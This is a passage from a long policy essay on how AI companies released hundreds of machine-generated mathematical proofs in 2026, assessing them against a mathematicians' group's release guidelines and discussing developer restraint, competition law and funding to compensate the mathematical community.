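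He recognised that the nine members were not a representative sample of a very divided profession, that the companies could ignore whatever they said, and that OpenAI, with its much larger publicity operation, would try to spin it. Jérôme Buzzi commented under the post that companies could easily have hired academics to help them meet academic standards if they had been at all interested. He thought mathematicians would do better to organise themselves.

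The next two weeks showed that both men had a point. OpenAI cited AGMAI's advice while declining its main request, which is close to what Hairer had feared. But the October release disclosed how many problems the model had attempted, which OpenAI had not done in August. AGMAI seems to have helped, but it can't take all the credit, because Simon Willison had asked for that number long before the group existed.

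### What AGMAI asked for

The group began by asking mathematicians what responsible release would mean, given that OpenAI had announced it had many results but had not provided details. It received more than 600 replies. AGMAI says a "clear plurality" of respondents supported its recommendations. A plurality may be less than half, and people who answer such a survey within a week are probably those who feel most strongly. The group also couldn't ask about the papers themselves, because the respondents hadn't seen them.

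Three principles follow from the replies. Companies should release significant results responsibly and as soon as possible. If they publish mathematics that nobody understands yet, they must take responsibility for getting it understood, including by paying for some of the work. The mathematical community should lead that work, even when a company produced the results.

The detailed advice depends on whether anyone understands the paper. If a mathematician fully understands it and takes responsibility for it, AGMAI wants her to post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as mathematicians have always done. The new rules are for papers that even the people who prompted the model don't understand. AGMAI strongly recommends that companies not use such papers as marketing, because of the burden on everyone else. The other rules are more technical, and the October release met some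 better than others.

| What AGMAI recommends | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Search the literature and cite related ideas, even if the model found them independently | Promised better citations in future releases |
| Have a model rewrite each proof as a conventional, readable paper | Quality varied; promised better exposition in future releases |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of changes | Used its own GitHub repository, with a citation block for each paper and earlier versions kept public |
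| Name the model and give the prompts, summarised reasoning, time and cost for each result | Called it an internal frontier model; gave prompts and reasoning summaries for ten results, and average computing for the rest |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible and state clearly what is missing | Formalised the main results of 300 manuscripts |
| Explain how AI came to be used on each problem, how the problems were chosen and how many similar ones the model failed to solve | Gave a total of about 4,000 attempted; the method of choosing is unclear |

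OpenAI had only a week between the guidelines and the release, which partly excuses this. Moving 722 manuscripts to an independent repository takes time, and OpenAI says it is still looking for a community-hosted alternative. Its current repository has some of the features AGMAI wanted, including a public log in which OpenAI records changes, but it isn't independent. If OpenAI wanted to remove an embarrassing paper and its history, nobody else would have the authority to stop it, although other people have presumably made copies.

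OpenAI has less excuse for the missing prompts. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt, so the full set would be a few hundred prompts, which the company must already have. Leech and colleagues found prompts for ten results. Perhaps the prompts are nearly identical and ten are enough to show the method, but then OpenAI could have said so. For the other results, a reader can't tell whether the prompt contained a hint or the model found the key idea by itself.

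AGMAI's most demanding request was probably about readability. It accepted that models might not write as well as a good human author, but it expected companies to get as close as their models could rather than leave the job to mathematicians. According to Constantin, OpenAI lists the paper on the Riemann zeta function as an exception to its standard procedure because a person edited it to make it easier to read, so people presumably did not edit most of the others.

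Formal proof went better. According to OpenAI's figures, reported in Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), formal proofs cover the main results of 300 of the 719 manuscripts that remained after it withdrew three. This is the often-quoted 42%, which is a share of the manuscripts, not of the 372 problems. People have to check the other 419 manuscripts by reading them.

In its guidelines, AGMAI also wants each formal proof to come with a file called formalization.yaml, which describes the contents, and a challenge file for Comparator, a program that helps outsiders confirm that the code proves the intended statement. OpenAI was already doing this in August. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, OpenAI's file for that release listed twelve main results, where to find each one in the code and which axioms it used. Readers could check whether the formal statements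 matched the theorems by reading twelve statements rather than 249 pages. The file also disclosed that the release was only "agent-reviewed".

OpenAI generally did best on the rules that suit software, such as version histories and machine-checked proofs, for which it had the tools and staff. It did worst on the rule that would have slowed its own work, and on those that require someone to know a field's literature and care about its readers.

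### Releases since October

The later releases are harder to assess because less is known about how they came about. At least one of OpenAI's two optimisation results of 24 November, the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, has passed Lean's checks. It is unclear how many other problems the company tried at the time.

AGMAI wrote its guidelines for all AI companies, and Anthropic needed them at least as much as the others did. In July, Alpöge announced his counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in a tweet during the World Cup final, rather than in a preprint. The tweet had more than 39 million views by 27 July, according to Hammersley. The announcement came two months before the guidelines, and a counterexample that anyone can check quickly needs less support than a long proof. But it is hard to think of a better example of a result that also served as publicity.

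His enormous proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November met the rule on formal proof about as fully as anyone could, but it came nowhere near meeting the rule on readable papers. AGMAI would have had Anthropic use its own models to write at least a decent draft of a readable paper, rather than leave that to mathematicians elsewhere. An unreadable proof that is certainly correct may still be better than a long wait, because nobody needs to spend another year trying to prove the hypothesis, even if they would like to know why it is true.

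Other mathematicians have since asked for less. In late October, 32 of them from universities, government and industry met at Harvard for two days. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for better repositories, as AGMAI did, and for subject experts to guide the construction of reusable libraries of formal proofs. None of its seven top recommendations is for companies to stop testing models or delay anything, although AGMAI's request was less than four weeks old and OpenAI had already turned it down. The report instead recommends sustained partnerships with industry, guided by mathematicians. Industry's presence at the summit may explain the difference, and so may the summit's purpose of planning for the future.

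Anthropic's 2 December answer to the invariant subspace problem came from an internal model, so it went against that request too. It otherwise looks like an improvement, since the paper is short and formally checked. If the Anthropic researchers who confirmed the argument fully understand it, then under AGMAI's ordinary rules one of them should take responsibility for the paper, submit it to a journal and give talks on it. Anthropic has had only a few days to arrange this, but it did release the paper under Claude's name.

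## Can one developer hold back if its rivals do not?

When OpenAI heard in September that someone might have solved two Millennium problems, it ran its newest model on all the open ones. If it had left them to mathematicians, a rival with a similar model could still have solved them and taken the credit. A developer considering restraint has to weigh how much holding back would protect the field against what the developer would lose to its rivals.

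### Why companies want famous problems

Companies used to show their progress in mathematics with benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers, but they have nearly run out of hard benchmarks. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version (QbitAI, "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!", September 2026), so a company can't impress many people by raising the score to 99%.

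An AI company can attract publicity by solving a problem that has defeated mathematicians for a century. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that a company spending $2,000 on tokens is buying evidence of what its model can do rather than a theorem, so that "the measure is itself the product being sold". He adds that this evidence has value only while there are mathematicians who can certify it. Companies therefore have some reason to keep the field healthy. But a company gets all the publicity from its own announcement, while every developer shares the benefit of a healthy field, so each has an incentive to leave the restraint to others.

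Famous open problems are also running out. Leech and colleagues found that the October release apparently included proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models rank as most important. If a company waits a year, its rivals may have solved most of the rest.

Investors are another possible audience. Anthropic went public on 19 November, selling about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record (Associated Press, "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever", November 2026). Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis the next day using internal Claude models (djbinder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026). The timing may be a coincidence. A company that wanted to use the proof to sell shares would have announced it before the sale, and Alpöge had already been working on it for about six weeks. The proof also didn't support the share price for long, since the shares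 fell below the offer price within a week (Thomas Terrats, "Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?", Fortune, December 2026).

### A truce between two developers

Suppose two developers each decide, once a quarter, whether to race for a field's famous problems or hold back. Suppose also that both would rather hold back together than race together, perhaps because racing uses up computing, staff time and mathematicians' goodwill. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for the companies.

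| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. They both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

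The companies will meet again next quarter, however, which gives them a reason to behave. Suppose each holds back for as long as the other does, but races for ever after the other has raced once. A developer that breaks this truce gains 1 now, because it gets 4 instead of 3. It then loses 2 in every later quarter, because it gets 1 instead of 3. Let *d* be the value it puts on the next quarter relative to this one, so that the quarter after next is worth *d*², and so on. The truce lasts if the later losses are at least as large as the immediate gain:

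2(*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …) ≥ 1

The sum in brackets equals *d*/(1 − *d*), so the condition becomes *d* ≥ 1/3. Dividing the gain from racing alone by the difference between racing alone and racing together, (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), gives the same threshold.

On these numbers, a truce looks easy if each company immediately sees what the other has done, since few companies care less than a third as much about next quarter as about this one. But a company can use an internal model in secret. It gets little publicity that way, but it can improve its tools and build up a stock of proofs, as OpenAI did before it announced in September that it had solved more than 100 problems. If a developer can collect 4 for two quarters before its rival finds out, the truce holds only if *d*² is at least 1/3, so *d* must be at least 0.58. If it can hide for a year, *d* must be at least 0.76.

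New competitors also make a truce less valuable. Suppose both companies value the next quarter at 60% of this one, but there is a 50% chance that a third developer will end the truce before then by racing. Another quarter of truce is then worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 of this one, which is below the threshold, so they might as well race now.

A company has more to gain from racing when it is about to sell shares. If it expects racing alone to be worth 8 in the quarter of the sale, the threshold rises to (8 − 3)/(8 − 1), or 71%. Its rival can see the sale coming and may race first. A very famous unsolved problem could have a similar effect, because the prize for solving it can be won only once.

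All of this assumes that the companies want a truce. The tokens for OpenAI's ten August results cost about $2,000, so a company saves little money by not racing. Both companies may prefer that both publish famous proofs. If racing together were worth 3 to each and holding back together only 2, they would have no dilemma, and playing repeatedly wouldn't give them a reason to hold back. The loss would fall on mathematicians, who aren't players in this game. OpenAI defended its tests on open problems as a way to build better tools, which is a reason to continue even if every rival stopped. This suggests that OpenAI, at least, doesn't want to leave the race.

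### When one optimist is enough

Developers could release too much even if they cared only about the common good. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe situations in which each member of a group can act alone, on its own judgement. If the action would be harmful, the member who most underestimates the harm is the one who acts. They call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

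For example, suppose six developers could each publish something that would do more harm than good, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile. The chance that all six judge correctly is 0.8^6, or about 26%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 74%. With three developers it would be about 49%. In general, if *N* developers each have a chance *p* of making this mistake, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

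The formula holds only if the developers make their mistakes independently. They hire people from one another and read much of the same research, so they probably tend to make the same mistakes. If all six always reached the same judgement, the chance of a harmful release would be only 20%. But a company that expects to profit from a release is likely to overestimate its value, which would raise the chance again.

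One remedy Bostrom and colleagues offer is for each developer to demand stronger evidence before it acts alone. In their model, every agent's estimate of an action's value contains a random error. If there is only one agent, it should go ahead when its estimate is above zero. With four agents, each should wait until its estimate is about one standard deviation of the error above zero. In practice, a developer that is the only one to favour a release should ask what the others have noticed. OpenAI couldn't have learned much from that question in October, because its rivals may not have had the same proofs to withhold.

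Another remedy is a majority vote. If at least four of the six developers had to approve a release, the chance of a harmful one would fall from 74% to about 2%. But Bostrom and colleagues don't settle who should vote. If only companies capable of the release take part, the vote leaves out any company that thought the capability harmful and chose not to develop it. It also leaves out everyone else the release would affect, such as mathematicians if the model disrupts mathematics.

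#### Could the same argument suppress good work?

The same arithmetic applies if every developer has a veto. Suppose a release would do more good than harm, but all six developers must agree to it, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly objecting. The chance that at least one blocks it is again 74%. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse. With these numbers, giving every developer a veto would stop good releases as often as letting each developer decide alone would allow bad ones.

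*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that history is full of people who did good by defying a consensus, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who told his colleagues to wash their hands. It adds that people already face strong pressure to conform, so a general principle of conformity would add "one more source of drag on progress". Bostrom and colleagues concede that the principle might not have improved history on the whole, but reply that science used to discourage independence far more than it does now, when researchers win prizes for being first. That reply fits AI companies well, since people there already seem eager to publish a famous proof.

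A complaint about harm can easily sound like a call for suppression, as some reactions to the October release show. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) noted that people had widely mocked the Association for Human Mathematics for complaining that mathematicians hadn't asked for the work. He imagined G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught mathematician who sent him pages of strange identities, who had asked for those. The comparison is a good argument against requiring anyone to get permission before proving a theorem, but a much weaker one against asking a company to wait a month before publishing 372 results, because everyone would still get the theorems. Aaronson himself wants mathematicians to press AI companies hard to behave better.

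One commenter on the LessWrong post suggested a compromise: "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." A developer could apply this by forming its own view of a release and consulting others before it acts. That works only if it consults them early enough to change the decision. OpenAI consulted AGMAI too late for that, asking how to publish results it already had.

### How long would one company's restraint last?

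A developer's closest rivals can sometimes catch up very quickly. Alpöge needed only a day to get half of OpenAI's August results from Claude, although OpenAI's announcement had told him which problems to try. Rivals also make discoveries without such hints. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models "in recent months", their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact timing, so it isn't clear whether they found the same weaknesses, or how far apart in time. Still, one company's silence would evidently not have stopped the other from making this kind of discovery.

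Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, take longer. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when each major open-weight model came out and when a proprietary model on public sale had first matched its score on a combined index of AI abilities. Several of the major models were roughly two to six months behind at launch:

| Open-weight model | Days behind at launch |
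|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar average lag of about four months. The lag also depends on the subject. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity. None of these figures measures the lag on open problems in mathematics, which could be shorter or longer.

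The figures also start from the day a proprietary model went on sale, and Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If every leading developer kept its new model private for three months, outsiders would probably wait three months longer for an open-weight equivalent. If only OpenAI did so, they would wait hardly any longer, because the makers of open-weight models could still catch up with Claude.

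Falling costs gradually let more people afford to solve a problem. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games had fallen 13-fold a year on average. At that rate, the $2,000 worth of tokens behind OpenAI's ten August results would cost about $154 a year later, or $15 per result.

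The average doesn't show how much the decline slows over time. The cost of a new level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. The table applies each rate for a full year to two of OpenAI's efforts.

| Yearly fall in cost | Ten August results | Navier–Stokes tokens |
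|---|---|---|
| Original cost | $2,000 | $6.5 million |
| 4.7-fold | $426 | $1.4 million |
| 13-fold | $154 | $500,000 |
| 75-fold | $27 | $87,000 |

After two years at the average rate, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost about $38,000, which is less than most American postdocs earn in a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower fall in price, of 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, the ten August results would cost $200 to $400 after one year. The price of research could fall more slowly still. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article commented that open-ended work also requires retries, checking and a person to approve the result, and expected the cost of all that to fall much more slowly than the price of a benchmark score.

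But price was hardly an obstacle for the August problems, because many departments could afford $2,000. People needed a good enough model and had to know which problems to give it. For problems like those, the lag between models is a better guide to how long restraint would last. Judging by that lag, one company could give a field a few extra months at most, and perhaps only days if a rival already has an equally good model. As the earlier example of a year's delay showed, the extra time is valuable mainly if somebody uses it.

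Restraint probably lasts longest for problems that aren't famous. OpenAI and Anthropic both worked on the Riemann hypothesis, so neither could have kept it open for long by leaving it alone. But a rival gets little publicity from answering a question known to a few dozen specialists, and many doctoral theses are about such questions. OpenAI could have left them out of the 4,000 problems it tried before October without much fear that Anthropic would rush to solve them all. A subscriber might solve a few, but someone who picks an obscure problem usually has some interest in understanding the answer. A company could therefore protect many students while giving up little, even if it kept competing to solve the famous problems.

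### Promises made together

Scientists have managed a joint pause before. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research that combined DNA from different sources until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. Bostrom and colleagues use this as an example of a group that overcame the unilateralist's curse. The microbiologists had the advantage of belonging to the same profession and restraining their own research, whereas mathematicians want AI companies to hold back for the sake of another profession.

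The largest joint commitment by AI companies so far is the White House accord of 29 September 2026. Six companies signed it with President Trump, and it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. They also promised to try to keep their tools from hacking into other systems (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Basu summed up the terms for Axios as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026).

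These terms would not have stopped the October release. A model that proves 372 results correctly is working as its designers intended, so it would pass the audit. AGMAI published its guidelines on the same day as the accord, but the reported terms include none of its requests.

The accord could still help indirectly by exposing secret use of internal models, one of the main weaknesses of any truce. According to Reuters' "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026), the six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. If a company promised not to run internal models on open problems, an independent auditor with access to its records could check whether it had kept the promise. Nobody has announced plans to add such a check.

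The joint statement on cryptography comes closer to what AGMAI wanted, because it covers results and internal use. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their findings. They are also strengthening the safeguards on their models, including internal ones, to stop people using them to find new ways of breaking common cryptographic systems. So two rivals can hold back at the same time when they agree about the danger. They also consulted the US government closely on what to disclose, and they had a direct interest in caution, since both are hurrying to replace the cryptography in their own systems.

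The two companies are still testing their models on cryptography. They argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A proof in pure mathematics doesn't help anyone carry out an attack, so the reason for withholding the cryptographic findings doesn't apply to it. The statement shows that companies can coordinate restraint, but it doesn't suggest that they would do so to protect a research field.

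### Would competition law allow a truce?

Competition law limits what rivals may promise each other, even for a good cause. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding by its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was the problem.

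The European Union forbids agreements that limit technical development as well as those that fix prices. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. EU law makes an exception for some agreements that promote progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit. Developers might struggle to use this exception for an agreement to hold back models, since it would mainly benefit mathematicians rather than the developers' own customers.

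The legal risk would depend on what the companies agreed to hold back. An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic to delay their next models would probably be the hardest to defend, because it would keep a product from people who want to buy it. An agreement to leave certain open problems alone would be easier to defend, because the companies give the proofs away, but a regulator might still see it as a limit on technical development. Common standards for citing earlier work and disclosing failures would probably raise few objections. No court seems to have ruled on any such agreement between AI developers.

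Companies can avoid much of this risk by making their promises separately. Each could publicly announce that it will follow AGMAI's guidelines whatever its rivals do, so everyone could see who had broken a promise. They could also ask a government to impose the same rule on all of them, since American law generally protects companies that lobby together, even for rules that reduce competition. Unlike a truce between OpenAI and Anthropic, a legal requirement would also bind new American developers. But it wouldn't necessarily bind the Chinese developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, which was only 64 days behind the best proprietary models when it came out.

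## Who should pay, and how could the money reach the field?

If one company's restraint usually delays disruption to a field by only a few months, people in the field will still have to live with most of it. So far they have also borne much of the burden, by refereeing without pay, abandoning thesis problems and paying for subscriptions to the models that caused the disruption. OpenAI and Anthropic have now started to contribute. Whether they owe more depends partly on who should bear the cost when one person's activity harms others, which is an old question in economics.

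### Four answers from economics

Arthur Pigou gave the best-known answer in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). In one of his examples, sparks from a railway's engines set fire to the woods beside the line. If the railway doesn't pay for the trees, it will run more trains than it would if it owned the woods. A government can correct this with a tax equal to the damage that each extra train does. By the same reasoning, the government should subsidise activities that benefit people who don't pay for them, and Pigou considered scientific research the most important example.

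OpenAI's October release burdened the people who check its papers and benefited the people who use them, so Pigou's reasoning supports both a tax and a subsidy. Nobody knows which should be larger. The practical benefits are small so far, and Leech and colleagues rated those of the theorem on the Riemann zeta function as "none". But the benefit comes from the theorems, while much of the burden comes from poor writing and missing citations, so a government could tax unreadable papers without discouraging anyone from proving theorems.

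Ronald Coase objected in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that preventing harm to one party harms the other. In one of his cases, a London confectioner's machinery disturbed a doctor who had built a consulting room next to it. The court sided with the doctor, but Coase pointed out that the confectioner could still have paid him to put up with the noise if the machinery was worth more than the consulting room. Had the court ruled the other way, the doctor could have paid for quiet. If bargaining costs nothing, the more valuable activity continues under either ruling, and the court decides only who pays whom.

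Suppose that proving a conjecture this year is worth $50,000 to a company in publicity, and that keeping it open is worth $80,000 in total to the ten people working on it. If the company needs their consent, it will leave the conjecture alone, because they would want at least $80,000. If it doesn't need their consent, the ten could offer it $60,000 to leave the conjecture alone. But they may never have heard of one another, and the students among them don't have $6,000 to spare for their share. Even if they paid OpenAI, Anthropic could solve the problem the following week.

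Coase knew that bargaining is often too expensive, and that who holds the right then matters a great deal. At present anyone has the right to try to solve any open problem. Giving that right only to the people already working on each problem would also cause trouble, because OpenAI would have to find everyone working on about 4,000 problems, and any one of them could hold out for an enormous payment.

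Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) argues that when bargaining fails, a cost should fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. AGMAI's request that developers tidy up their own proofs follows much the same reasoning, since language models make the job easy. Alex Townsend of Cornell suggested an even cheaper step, according to 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷* (2026). OpenAI could first publish the papers that Lean had checked, then post the others separately and ask for help with them. This would cost OpenAI almost nothing, and readers would not each have to work out which papers were safe to rely on.

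Calabresi's rule would put some of the cost on universities, because they can change what their hiring committees look for and OpenAI can't. Calabresi also cared about spreading losses. Losing $40,000 could end one student's career, while 40,000 people would hardly notice losing a dollar each.

In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test for changes that help some people and hurt others. A change passes if the winners gain enough that they could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. Kaldor gave the example of Britain's Corn Laws, whose repeal made grain cheaper and landlords poorer. He thought economists could say that the country as a whole had gained, but that whether to compensate the landlords was a political question.

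The October release could pass this test even if nobody ever paid a student anything. If its benefits exceed the losses, that is a reason to publish the results, but not a reason to leave the people who lost out uncompensated.

### Losing a race and damaging a commons

In 1410 two schoolmasters in Gloucester sued a rival who had opened a school nearby and forced them to cut their fees from 40 pence to 12. The court awarded them nothing. Most economists would agree with the court, because the parents gained what the schoolmasters lost, and the rival had not destroyed anything. If every business had to compensate the competitors it beat, few people would try to offer anything better.

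By contrast, when a factory poisons a lake, people who fish there lose their catch and nobody else gains the fish. Economists usually think the factory should pay for damage like this, or at least have a reason to stop.

The costs to mathematics include both kinds of loss:

| Loss | Competition or damage? |
|---|---|
| Someone else solves a student's problem first | Mostly competition |
| A university buys tokens instead of hiring a postdoc | Competition |
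| Specialists spend weeks on papers that nobody understands | Damage to a shared resource, their time |
| Editors and moderators can't keep up | Damage to a shared resource |
| People stop discussing unfinished work | Damage to a shared resource |
| Good problems run out faster than people find new ones | Damage to a shared resource, if Tao is right |
| A model reuses an idea without citing it | A breach of the field's rules, which a correction can partly repair |

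This sorting disfavors the people who have lost most. A doctoral student whose thesis problem disappeared on 6 October probably suffered more than any referee, but she has the weaker claim under this theory because she could have lost the problem to a professor in Bonn, who would have owed her nothing.

Races to be first are a partial exception. If two teams are about to prove the same theorem a month apart, the faster team gets nearly all the credit, but everyone else gets the theorem only a month sooner. Each team has a reason to spend much more on winning than that month is worth to the world. Economists have long worried about this kind of waste in patent races. Nobody can know whether Buckmaster and Alpöge would have solved the Navier–Stokes problem a few months later anyway, but if so, OpenAI's $6.5 million worth of tokens gave the public the solution only a few months sooner. Such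 waste is a good reason to give less credit for speed, but it doesn't show that OpenAI owes money to whoever comes second.

People can lose out by learning that an assumption they relied on is false. On 26 October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic puzzles. Many theorems depend on the hypothesis or on a stronger version of it. One is the furthest-pair theorem of Saha, Xu and Ye, a follow-up to the unit distance result. Their proof may be correct, but it assumes the stronger version, which the disproof also refutes. That is hard on the three of them, but few people would say that OpenAI should pay them for disproving the hypothesis.

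### Reading costs against computing costs

Reading the October papers would cost about $1.7 million (722 × 40 × $60), assuming one specialist spends 40 hours on each of the 722 manuscripts at $60 an hour. That rate is equivalent to about $120,000 for a full-time year.

The computing is harder to price. The earlier estimate for all 4,000 attempts, based on the rough figures of Leech and colleagues, was $0.4 million to $4 million. With these numbers, we can't tell whether reading the papers costs more than producing them. It depends mostly on how long a specialist needs:

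| Hours per manuscript | Cost of reading all 722 | Compared with the computing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0.2 million | Below the whole range |
| 40 | $1.7 million | Within the range |
| 80 | $3.5 million | Near the top |
| 200 | $8.7 million | More than twice the top |

Each extra hour of reading per manuscript adds about $43,000. Reading starts to cost more than computing at about 9 hours per manuscript under the low estimate of computing costs, and at about 92 hours under the high estimate.

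The number of hours needed depends on what counts as reading a manuscript. Formal proofs should save some time. If they halve the work on 300 manuscripts, the 40-hour cost estimate falls to about $1.4 million. Related manuscripts may also go faster together, and OpenAI grouped them into 372 families, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). But Justin Solomon of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said on a podcast that he hadn't got past the first few pages of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

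Understanding the results well enough to build on them would cost much more. The earlier estimate of 185 person-years, which assumes that a tenth of the problems each take five people a year, comes to about $22 million at the same rate, more than five times the high estimate for the computing. Collas likewise calls checking that a proof is correct "the cheap half", which software can now do, and says that reading, repairing and teaching it takes people years.

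Mathematicians like reading good papers, so some of this time isn't a loss. Someone who spends 40 hours on the zeta theorem because she finds it beautiful doesn't need compensation. A fair bill would cover reading only when people do it out of duty or to protect their own work, as when a survey respondent had to find out whether an incomprehensible AI paper had overtaken their project. It would also have to cover losses that can't be measured in hours, such as the conversations people no longer have because they are afraid of being beaten to a result.

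### What the developers have promised

AGMAI proposes that developers pay for work that helps people understand the mathematics they release, with more money for more important or complex results. It wants existing nonprofits that know how to distribute grants to choose what to fund, rather than developers or AGMAI itself. According to 凤凰网, the group suggested summer schools on difficult proofs and research groups that could study them for longer periods.

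Something close to this happened within about two weeks. On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026), a charity with a long record of funding mathematics, announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic. The foundation will invite proposals and award grants for workshops, conferences and other activities. EconoTimes reported that the $15 million combines money and resources. OpenAI's share is $5 million, and it will also supply models and computing. Anthropic's $5 million includes computing and access to Claude, according to 凤凰网. If the foundation provides the rest, a third of the funding will come from a charity that did not cause the disruption.

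Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) presented the pledge as a response to mathematicians' anger. That anger is probably part of the reason, but OpenAI had promised workshops before the Association for Human Mathematics complained about the release.

The $5 million would cover the cost of spending 40 hours reading each October manuscript nearly three times over, but less than a quarter of the $22 million cost of understanding the best of them. It was also a fixed sum, and neither company seems to have increased its contribution to match the several more famous problems their models have settled since then, including the Riemann hypothesis. A fixed gift doesn't work like Pigou's tax, because the developer still pays nothing extra for publishing another unreadable paper.

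It is also hard to find out what anyone has received. OpenAI gave no dates for its workshops when it made the pledge, and by early December neither the companies nor the foundation seemed to have announced any grants from the $15 million. Inviting and judging proposals takes time, so seven weeks without an announcement isn't suspicious, but a student who lost her topic in October needs help this winter.

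For its results of 26 October, OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand the manuscripts, which it called "raw research data". The experts also advised on how to release each result. This approach may help sooner, and it puts responsibility for understanding closer to the time of publication, as AGMAI wanted. But OpenAI chose the shepherds, whereas AGMAI wanted the community to lead the work.

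The largest gift from OpenAI may be its free ChatGPT accounts for 100,000 scientists and mathematicians. If each account were worth as much as a $200-a-month Pro subscription, the total would be $240 million a year. The real value is surely lower, because OpenAI can serve an account for less than it charges and many of these people wouldn't have paid $200. The accounts still matter to students who had been paying for subscriptions themselves, but a referee who doesn't use AI gets no benefit and probably has more papers to read as a result.

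Developers generally find it cheaper to give access than money. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April, it promised up to $100 million in credits for using its model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Maintainers can use credits to scan code for flaws, but not to pay someone to read the results. Curl's maintainers were short of people to do that reading.

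Money can reach mathematicians through nonprofits. Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund*, whose founding donor is the trading firm XTX Markets, awards grants through open calls. According to Georgia Tech's *Anton Leykin Awarded AI for Math Fund Grant*, the first round gave $18 million to 29 teams. That averages about $620,000 per team. But the fund pays for open-source tools and AI training datasets, among other things, so some of the money makes models better at mathematics. A fund meant to repair disruption would need different rules, even if the same people ran it.

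### Does the money buy influence?

Many mathematicians would object to taking any money from a company. Sloman reported that the Leiden Declaration's signatories wanted independent funding so that mathematicians would keep a say in how their field develops. The Association for Human Mathematics had called for a complete break with OpenAI a week before the pledge.

Medicine gives good reason to worry about company funding. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that studies of drugs and medical devices reached favourable conclusions more often when the manufacturer had paid for them. Mathematicians are safer from this problem because a sponsor can't make a false theorem true, but funding could still influence what they choose to study and what they are willing to say about the company.

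Routing the money through a foundation helps with the second danger, because a mathematician who criticises OpenAI won't be applying to OpenAI for her next grant. David Spergel, the Simons Foundation's president, said that the mathematical community must lead the discussions. But the foundation's staff will know that the companies can decline to renew their support.

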